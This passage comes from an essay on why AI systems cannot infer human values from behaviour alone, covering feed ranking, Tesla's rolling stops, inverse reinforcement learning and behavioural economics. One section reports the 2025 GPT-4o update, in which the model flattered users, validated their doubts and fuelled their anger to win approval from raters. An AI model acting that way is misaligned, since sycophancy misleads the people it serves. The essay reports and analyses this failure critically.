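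They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Milli and colleagues suggest that ranking by engagement exploits automatic reactions that users would not endorse if they chose deliberately. (How far clicks alone could ever reveal what people want is a further problem.)

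As a possible remedy, the researchers simulated a feed based on what users said. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the user's own side. The proportion of political tweets attacking opponents stayed about the same.

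Even when people's considered preferences replaced their impulses, some people evidently still liked to see the other side attacked. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that took hostility into account when breaking ties between equally rated tweets. It greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more from their own side. That improvement came from the researchers' own judgement that less hostility is better, which was not in the users' ratings. Their simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

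More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform, now called X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed. The correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote values that users ranked lower. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

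Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain part of this. People often reply to posts because they object to them, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times more heavily than a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may then see more posts like it, argue with those, and see more still. The researchers have not tested this causally. Their data on individual behaviour contain 961 likes, reposts and replies. Only 6.8 per cent of engagement events were replies, which suggests about 65 replies.

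If they are right, "impulse" describes only some of what goes wrong. A user who argues with a post she finds cruel may be acting on her values after careful thought. The platform's mistake is to count her objection as a request for more posts like it. Here engagement, like medical spending, is a convenient record used in place of what matters.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can also approve in the moment of something that is bad for them. In late April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as pursuing human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers, so that the answers look better without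 being better.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on descriptive data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

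A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Nobody has decided that flattery is good, and neither signal has changed its scores. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

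Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

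OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days of the launch and then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but some might stay satisfied with it for years. Testing against the Model Spec could still catch the problem for those users.

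OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and the company thinks the ratings were one of several changes that may have contributed.

### Tesla's rolling stops

By contrast, Tesla designed the rolling stops that led to its 2022 recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. Visibility had to be sufficient, with no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

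Tesla does not mention in the report that its software learned this behaviour from drivers. The software may have used machine learning to recognise cars and pedestrians, but the decision to roll depended on the listed conditions. Tesla's engineers may have had ordinary drivers in mind when they wrote those conditions, though the company does not explain in the report why it added the function. The recall is therefore poor evidence about the dangers of imitation. It also covers only software released between October 2020 and early 2022, so it doesn't show what later versions learned from drivers.

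The function raised the risk of collision, though Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. After two meetings with the regulator, the company decided to switch it off. Amazon had a harder task because its engineers could neutralise the words they knew about but had no list of conditions to delete.

### Whether "biased data" is explanation enough

Kim and colleagues attribute most cases of algorithmic bias to machines that learn values from prejudiced people, and count these cases as instances of the naturalistic fallacy. A statistician might reply that the designers had biased data, meaning that the sample differed systematically from the population it was supposed to represent, or that the measurements differed systematically from the quantity of interest. The table shows how much a fuller record of the same kind would have helped.

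| System | Descriptive input | What it stood in for | Would more data of the same kind have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Ten years of CVs | Who would do the job well | Perhaps, if past hiring was fair |
| Health-care program | Medical spending | Who most needs extra care | No |
| Twitter's ranking | Engagement | What users want to see | Probably not |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Whether an answer is good | Perhaps a little |
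| Tesla's rolling stop | None reported | Whether the car should stop fully | Does not apply |

The statistician's account is enough to explain the health-care program's bias. Its designers apparently had a sensible standard but wrongly believed that spending tracked illness equally well in everyone. Measuring illness more directly removed most of the bias, and understanding why doesn't require a theory about "is" and "ought". The distinction is still useful, because a designer who writes down "the sickest patients should get help" is more likely to notice that the program predicts spending instead.

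Tay's data were probably also a biased sample, in that the people who sent it abuse were unlike most Twitter users. A more representative sample of tweets would have made Tay less offensive, but it would still have contained some abuse. Microsoft would probably not have been satisfied with a chatbot that was abusive as often as the average user.

What would have fixed Amazon's tool depends on how the company had hired. If it had treated men and women fairly and the only problem was that the tool favoured applicants who resembled past employees, a better choice of what to predict might have been enough. If it had discriminated, an accurate record of its decisions would contain the discrimination, and more CVs would only teach the tool to copy it more precisely. The principle that equally qualified women should have the same chance is not in such a record, so anyone who calls the record biased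 is applying a standard from outside it. For this reason, Kim and colleagues argue that designers need principles from outside their training data to evaluate it.

They also doubt that designers could solve the problem by finding unprejudiced people for a system to imitate. Behavioural research suggests that people who sincerely reject discrimination can still favour their own group without noticing. Even moral philosophers' judgements are as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as everyone else's.

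The distinction is most useful for Twitter and GPT-4o. Twitter could have recorded every click accurately and still have promoted political tweets that users did not want. OpenAI's ratings came only from people who chose to rate answers, which may have introduced ordinary bias. But the company also looked at side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use before the launch, and these trials did not reveal the problem. OpenAI could not have learned from more approval data that flattery was a fault. It had already identified flattery as a fault in its Model Spec, but had no launch test for it.

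## Can a system work out what people value from what they do alone?

At least 600 of the 1,000 drivers at the invented stop sign rolled through it and also said that drivers should stop. Some of them may have been careless and later wished they had stopped. Others may have wanted to save a few seconds and given the interviewer a respectable answer. A car built to serve drivers' values should stop for the careless ones and roll for the others, so a program that learns only from their driving must have some way to tell the two groups apart.

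In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a system cannot work out what people value from their behaviour alone. This is true even if the system knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour would not help.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward fit the person's actual policy π if

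*p*(*R*) = π

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people choose the best action or miss it only through random slips, and then solves for the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the program has to infer both the reward and the planner, which is how people choose actions given that reward.

A driver rolls through the junction when it is empty and stops when a pedestrian is waiting. The table gives five explanations of her driving, with rewards invented for the example.

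| Explanation | Rewards at an empty junction | Rewards with a pedestrian waiting | How she chooses | What a car maximising her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does | Stop 0, roll 1 | Stop 1, roll 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Drive as she does |
| She wants nothing | Stop 0, roll 0 | Stop 0, roll 0 | Acts this way whatever the rewards are | Anything |
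| She is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what she does | Stop 0, roll −1 | Stop −1, roll 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Stop at an empty junction and roll at a pedestrian |
| She wants to stop but rushes | Stop 1, roll 0 | Stop 1, roll 0 | Takes the quicker action if the junction is empty, otherwise the one with the highest reward | Always stop |
| She wants never to stop but bungles it | Stop −1, roll 0 | Stop −1, roll 0 | Takes the quicker action if the junction is empty, otherwise the one with the lowest reward | Always roll |

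All five explanations predict the same driving, so watching her gives no evidence for one over another. But cars built on them would behave very differently, and two would endanger the pedestrian.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "degenerate pairs" for the perfectly rational driver, the driver who wants nothing and the perfectly irrational driver. Anyone can construct these pairs from any policy without knowing anything else about the person. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs that behaviour. The driver who wants nothing is one example.

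The driver who bungles never stopping comes from the driver who rushes, by reversing both components. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applied to the reversed reward, it gives

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour stays the same.

A machine that acts on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour can serve that person badly. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and a car must either stop or roll. If the car always stops but the driver values rolling at 1 and stopping at −1, it falls 2 points short of what she wanted, the largest shortfall possible. If the car instead tosses a coin to decide, the expected shortfall is at most 1, and no other policy has a lower maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a machine does,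 some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will leave it with at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Most people would reject the explanation that a driver wants never to stop but keeps stopping by mistake, because it seems contrived. Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the facts equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

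Suppose the shortest program for a driver's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. Given a fitting planner and reward, a program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, which might take 50 extra bits of code. Any fitting pair must therefore be at least 9,950 bits long, or the policy would have a program shorter than 10,000 bits.

Two added instructions turn the policy into the perfectly rational driver. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the other picks the action with the highest reward. If these instructions add 100 bits, the resulting pair is at most 10,100 bits long, which is within 150 bits of the minimum. The other degenerate pairs add about as few bits.

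A realistic explanation probably needs many more bits, because it has to include how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much stronger. If it took 12,000 bits, a standard rule that halves the probability for each additional bit would give it almost no probability compared with the degenerate pairs.

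Armstrong and Mindermann can only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. Part of their argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An explanation that matches human judgement would therefore contain information about the people judging that the behaviour does not.

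Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour would fail to identify what they value even if the conjecture were false. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to an explanation, so the explanation that a driver wants to stop but rushes is about as simple as the explanation that the driver wants never to stop but is bad at acting on it.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the realistic explanation, but they would already have to know which explanation that was. Measuring running time along with length does not make the method work, nor does requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex. Using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and a different one in the rest could satisfy that requirement.

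### Normative assumptions

People often agree in how they interpret one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions. A value learner needs some too.

In the stop sign example, a designer could assume that drivers want to avoid hitting pedestrians. This rules out the perfectly irrational driver, the one who wants never to stop and the one who wants nothing. It leaves the driver who wants to roll through empty junctions and the one who would like to stop but rushes. To decide between them, the designer needs a further assumption, perhaps that habits people fall into when they are late do not express their values.

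Looking inside the person might reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either.

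If Alice's decisions came from a readable program, an observer could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would have to know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain. An observer could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who infers her motives from that hand already relies on many normative assumptions, presumably including that she tries to get what she wants.

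The same ambiguity occurs in advertising. If a shopper buys something after seeing a manipulative advert, she may want it, or the advert may have led her to choose badly. A system that assumes she wants it can raise its estimate of how well it serves her by showing her more such adverts.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, with the reward function as the "ought". But what a driver wants is a fact about her. Even if a machine inferred it with certainty, we would need a further premise to conclude that the machine ought to serve her.

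Their normative assumptions also mix two kinds of claim. Whether she noticed the sign is a fact an experimenter could investigate. Whether a roll made out of habit should count as expressing her values is harder to treat as a factual question, because people could agree on everything about the habit and still disagree about that.

### Attempts to learn people's biases

Some researchers had already tried to infer biases and preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A program that treats the smoking as a choice with some random error could predict the smoking well but still get the smoker's values wrong.

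They modelled two departures from rational choice: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. To model the inconsistency, they divided the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is a measure of impatience. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth about 3.2 and the $110 about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

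Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated person choosing where to eat. In three episodes, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that didn't allow for time-inconsistent choices inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because someone who sets out for the café can give in to temptation when the route passes the doughnut shop.

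They also asked 120 people, in two groups, to explain a person's path. One group saw a path that headed towards the café but ended at the doughnut shop, and gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation. The other group saw a longer route to the café that avoided passing the shop, and favoured explanations in which the person was avoiding temptation. This agrees with the model, although both groups had already seen two episodes suggesting that the person preferred the café.

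None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Evans and colleagues specified in advance which kinds of mind the program could consider, and these did not include a person who wants bad meals and plans perversely. The figure of 0.59 also depended on the researchers' starting assumptions, and it rose when they assumed that heavy random error was less likely. They measured success by agreement with human judges, who share the assumptions that a program lacks.

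In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn the planner itself. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how they trained a neural network on examples with known rewards and behaviour, so that it could learn how a reward leads to behaviour. In a version without known rewards, the planner started close to rational and then adapted to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann called the approach a promising first try.

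If a researcher knows what people are rewarded for, that knowledge comes from outside their behaviour. For example, a researcher could pay drivers in a simulator according to a published score, record how they fall short of the best possible result, and use the pattern of mistakes to interpret their driving on real streets. This assumes that the drivers were trying to earn the money and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody is paying them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the researcher could not confirm either from a record of street driving.

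### Recent results on inference

Later research has made clearer how much remains unknown even after someone assumes a particular planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, they also generate the same data, so no method of analysing those data can tell them apart.

As Rawat and Rust explain, the probabilities of different actions reveal only differences in value. At the stop sign, rolling scored about 2.2 units more than stopping. Drivers might have gained 2.2 from rolling and nothing from stopping, or gained nothing from rolling and lost 2.2 by stopping. An engineer deciding whether drivers would want a bypass around the junction needs to know which. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a restriction, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero.

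Rawat and Rust warn that if the restriction is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The stop sign example shows how badly wrong they can be. The usual model assumes that all 1,000 drivers weighed stopping against rolling. Suppose instead that 850 of them rolled through without considering the sign. Of the 150 who did consider it, 50 rolled and 100 stopped. For these 150 drivers, the reward for stopping exceeds the reward for rolling by ln(100/50), or about 0.69.

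Both models predict that exactly 90 per cent of drivers will roll through, but they imply different preferences. If 800 drivers are on autopilot, the remaining 200 split evenly, so the majority preference changes once the number on autopilot passes 800. The count of 900 and 100 doesn't show how many were on autopilot.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, meaning that people do not choose in the way the model assumes. The method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. The paper distinguishes this from statistical misspecification, in which the program's formulas are not flexible enough to represent the behaviour or the values. A poor fit can reveal a statistical problem, but the model fits the autopilot example perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of the behavioural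 one.

Researchers who study travel face a similar difficulty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on route choice, warns that when a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, the reward it learns can reflect them. For example, if drivers avoid a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed, a program that assumes they know it is open will infer that they dislike the bridge. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole picture of the world as only partly revealed by its behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

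People also learn as they go. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who acts badly at first and then improves. They consider learners whose average shortfall disappears over time and learners whose choices settle into a pattern that favours better actions. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee is possible for others. The results depend heavily on the assumption that the person is improving, which lets the observer give more weight to later behaviour. That assumption would mislead an observer watching someone slide into a bad habit.

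Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. A designer who needs only those predictions can still make them without knowing the true reward.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring minds

Psychologists and economists have described the same difficulty less formally. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, distinguish predicting what people will do from inferring the mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. They call a task an inversion problem if its real goal is to infer a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure.

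One thought experiment involves a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist crisps, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that he eats every bag, and orders larger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but he ends up eating far more crisps than he wants to. More data would improve the predictions without correcting the mistake of treating what he eats as what he wants. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that modern algorithms are accurate, and that the problem is that they learn preferences from biased behaviour.

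Expert judgement presents the same problem. A program that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because independent evidence of a patient's condition is rarely available. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that predicts their diagnoses will also reproduce the errors they make when tired. As far as Kleinberg et al. know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

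Their remedy is a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, which a program can use in reverse to infer mental states from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew measures only the time a sound takes to return, but can use physics to calculate the distance from that time and the water's temperature, pressure and salinity.

An audit of Facebook suggests what such a theory might look like. The post-ranking algorithm placed posts from friends of another ethnic group lower, although users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The friend-suggestion algorithm did not show this pattern, and people choose new friends more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg et al. conclude that automatic behaviour explains part of the difference between the two algorithms.

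The comparison with sonar works better for radiologists than for the pantry. Engineers can test sonar by measuring the distance another way, and hospitals can sometimes find out later what was wrong with a patient, but nobody has an independent way to check whether the pantry's owner really prefers crisps or moderation.

Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that automatic responses are often useful and can be better than deliberate ones. An experienced driver brakes automatically near a school, and it would be strange to discard that habit as evidence of what she values. A theory could establish which of her actions were automatic, but someone would still have to decide which of those reflect her values.

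### How economists handle conflicting choices

Economists traditionally assumed that people's choices reveal their preferences, and judged policies by how well those policies satisfied them. This becomes difficult when a person's choices change with circumstances that seem irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to still judge policies by people's choices without claiming to know their underlying preferences.

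They record each choice with its surroundings. A choice situation consists of a set of options *X* and an ancillary condition *d*, which is a feature that may influence the person but should not matter to someone evaluating the options on the person's behalf. Examples are the time of choosing or the order of a list. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available:

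*x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if *y* is not chosen in any situation (*X*, *d*) where both *x* and *y* are available

They prove that this ranking never contains a cycle (such as A above B, B above C and C above A) if the theory of behaviour covers every finite set of options. It also makes the most distinctions between options of any ranking that never overrules a choice.

In an invented example, loosely based on a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), a worker places 100 orders, each for a free snack to be delivered the following week. The menu always contains an apple, a chocolate bar and a rice cake, and delivery is always at the same hour. She places 40 of the orders after lunch and picks the apple each time. The other 60 times, she orders late in the afternoon, when she is hungry, and picks the chocolate bar.

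She never picks the rice cake, so the apple and the chocolate bar both rank above it. They have no ranking against each other, because she sometimes picks each when the other is available. A program that counted her choices would conclude that she prefers chocolate by 60 to 40.

Bernheim and Rangel let analysts refine the ranking by excluding some choices, but want them to state and justify the reason. The rule they favour excludes choices in which the person misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose the afternoon ordering screen hid the apple in a submenu, and the software's records show that the worker never opened it. Analysts would drop all 60 afternoon choices and rank the apple above the chocolate bar. If she had opened the submenu on just one afternoon and still picked chocolate, the two would remain unranked.

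| Rule for excluding choices | Choices left | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude nothing | 100 | Apple and chocolate unranked |
| Exclude choices made without seeing every option, if she missed the apple on all 60 afternoons | 40 | Apple above chocolate |
| Exclude choices made while hungry | 40 | Apple above chocolate |
| Exclude choices made while not hungry | 60 | Chocolate above apple |
| Exclude whatever she does less often | 60 | Chocolate above apple |

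Both rules about hunger are defensible. People who choose at a distance from a reward may have more self-control, while people who choose close to it may appreciate it better. Bernheim and Rangel observe that we cannot decide between these positions from patterns of choice. Asking the worker which of her choices should count does not settle the matter, because her answer is another choice made at some time of day. Asking her which of her answers to trust would raise the same question.

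They also reject the rule of following whatever someone usually does. There are many ways to count how often someone makes a choice, and they can give different results. A person may also decide best under rare conditions, for instance if she understands her options only when they are presented unusually. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road. However often the visitors do this, it is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car coming from the right.

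Evidence that a person misunderstood their options can come from outside the choices themselves. Suppose a person picks one option after hearing a description and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, Bernheim and Rangel would trust the choice that relied on hearing. A simple test of what the person knew may be enough to show a misunderstanding. Where evidence is lacking, analysts can provisionally label a choice as suspect and leave it out, and anyone who disagrees can repeat the analysis with that choice included.

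Bernheim and Rangel's rule is deliberately narrow. It keeps choices that people make when their options are bad but they understand them clearly. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone who has never had much may settle for little without misunderstanding anything, and the rule would take her choices at face value.

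### Whether there is a true preference to find

Other behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors, which is called preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better decisions, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

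Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that inferring people's preferences by removing the errors from their choices treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists study the shell in detail but assume the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology. Once the errors are removed, a person might have no settled preference.

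In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money. Owning the mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

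Requiring people's choices to be consistent would not settle what they value either. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. The standard theory of rational choice rules out this combination. Someone could satisfy the theory by taking the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, and it gives no reason to prefer one of these patterns to the other.

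Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who pays more because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since one price is lower. Apples and chocolate bars have no such objective ranking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification does not need an inner agent if economists base it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This may remove the odd psychology, but attitudes can fit together in more than one way, as the gambles show.

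This objection has more force against value learning than against Bernheim and Rangel. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a true reward exists and show that too many others fit the behaviour equally well. Infante and colleagues raise the possibility that, for some choices, no true reward exists. Bernheim and Rangel do not need one. If a single student had both valuations of the mug, so that she would keep it in one condition and take $5 instead in the other, Bernheim and Rangel would leave the mug and the money unranked. A machine that had to choose for her would then have no guidance.

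How often this matters depends on how inconsistent people are. Li cites two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that people also differ in what they want, so correcting everyone in the same direction will misjudge some of them. They suggest that algorithms could act as thought partners and help each person work out a considered view. Such a system would learn from people's answers to its questions as well as from their behaviour.

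### Writing the rule down

Suppose researchers return to the stop sign with cameras that track drivers' eyes, and find that 850 of the 900 drivers who rolled through never looked at the sign. All 100 who stopped did look. If the researchers left out every driver who did not look at the sign, the inferred preference would change from 2.2 units in favour of rolling to 0.69 in favour of stopping.

Other researchers could check from the footage which drivers looked, but not whether drivers who failed to look should be left out. A critic might reply that regular users of a quiet junction have good reason not to look, and that their habit shows how little they care about stopping there. The critic could agree with the researchers about everything in the footage and still reject their rule. The rule mentions only eye movements, but it is a normative input because it commits the system to a standard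 for which behaviour counts.

Researchers who exclude nobody also adopt a rule, because fitting the usual model means assuming that whatever drivers do more often is what they value more, and that every departure from this is random. The rule is easy to overlook because it is part of a formula. If it is stated in words, critics can dispute and replace it. Anyone with the data can also put the 850 drivers back and see how much excluding them changed the answer.

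## Are people's moral judgements a normative input or another description?

An engineer who cannot infer drivers' values from their behaviour could ask them. In the invented stop-sign example, 700 of the 1,000 drivers said drivers should come to a full stop. Their answers are data about people, just as the count of rolling cars is, but they look more like a standard because they concern what drivers ought to do. Researchers have collected millions of such answers for machines to learn from.

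### Asking about facts and asking about rules

People's answers depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Suppose a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and a developer wants a program to enforce the ban. She could show people photographs of dogs, ask whether each dog has any of these features, and let a computer apply the rule to their answers. Or she could show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. Both methods should give the same results, because a dog breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the features.

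Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people's factual and normative judgements are not the same. They wrote four fictional codes, covering pets, dress in an office or school, school meals, and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited anything with at least one of three features. The dress code, for example, ruled out high skin exposure, clothes with text or images on them, and short shorts or skirts.

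For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a participant said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

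People who answered questions about features produced more violations. The share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. When the researchers tested each item separately, the difference was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals whose features people disagreed about. It was significant for only 3.5 per cent of comments. Chance alone could produce significant results for up to 5 per cent of items at the threshold they used, so the figure for comments means little by itself, and the average difference is better evidence.

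Some of this gap could arise because having any one of the three features is enough to break the rule. If a dog is a borderline case on all three, and each participant has an independent 20 per cent chance of saying yes to each one, then 49 per cent of participants will say yes at least once. Someone judging the dog as a whole might decide that it doesn't break the rule. But this can't be the full explanation, because participants who had read the rules also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

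Another possible explanation is that people who had read the rule knew more about the situation. A participant asked about "high skin exposure" might picture a night out, while one who has read the dress code might picture an office. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by adding a condition in which participants answered only questions about features but were told what the questions were for, such as evaluating whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. The answers still differed from direct judgements of violation. For meals and pets, the added context did not significantly change people's answers on average. For comments, it increased the proportion of items with a significant difference from about 4 per cent to 10 per cent.

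The researchers also tried, on a sample of items, asking about compliance instead of violation and having participants give their reasons before their verdict. Neither change had a significant effect. They tentatively suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small descriptive mistake, but saying that it breaks the code could lead to somebody losing their pet.

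The difference carried over to programs trained on the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgements as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on the feature answers were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had judged acceptable. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to direct judgements improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while moving to a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved it by only 2.1 per cent.

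This test assumes that the direct judgements are right, an assumption the researchers call arguable. They leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first and then apply the rule, as some designs for ethical machines do, or to reach a verdict and then give reasons. A landlord who wants to treat every dog alike might prefer the feature questions, even though they lead to harsher results. The size of the gap may also differ with other people and other items, because all the participants lived in the United States or Canada and worked through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and the researchers chose items in which at least one of the features was arguably present.

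A "normative" label in this experiment records that somebody thinks a dog breaks the pet code, though the same person may think the code is absurd. The standard is the code, which the researchers wrote, and the labels are data about how people apply it.

### What "descriptive" means to people who label data

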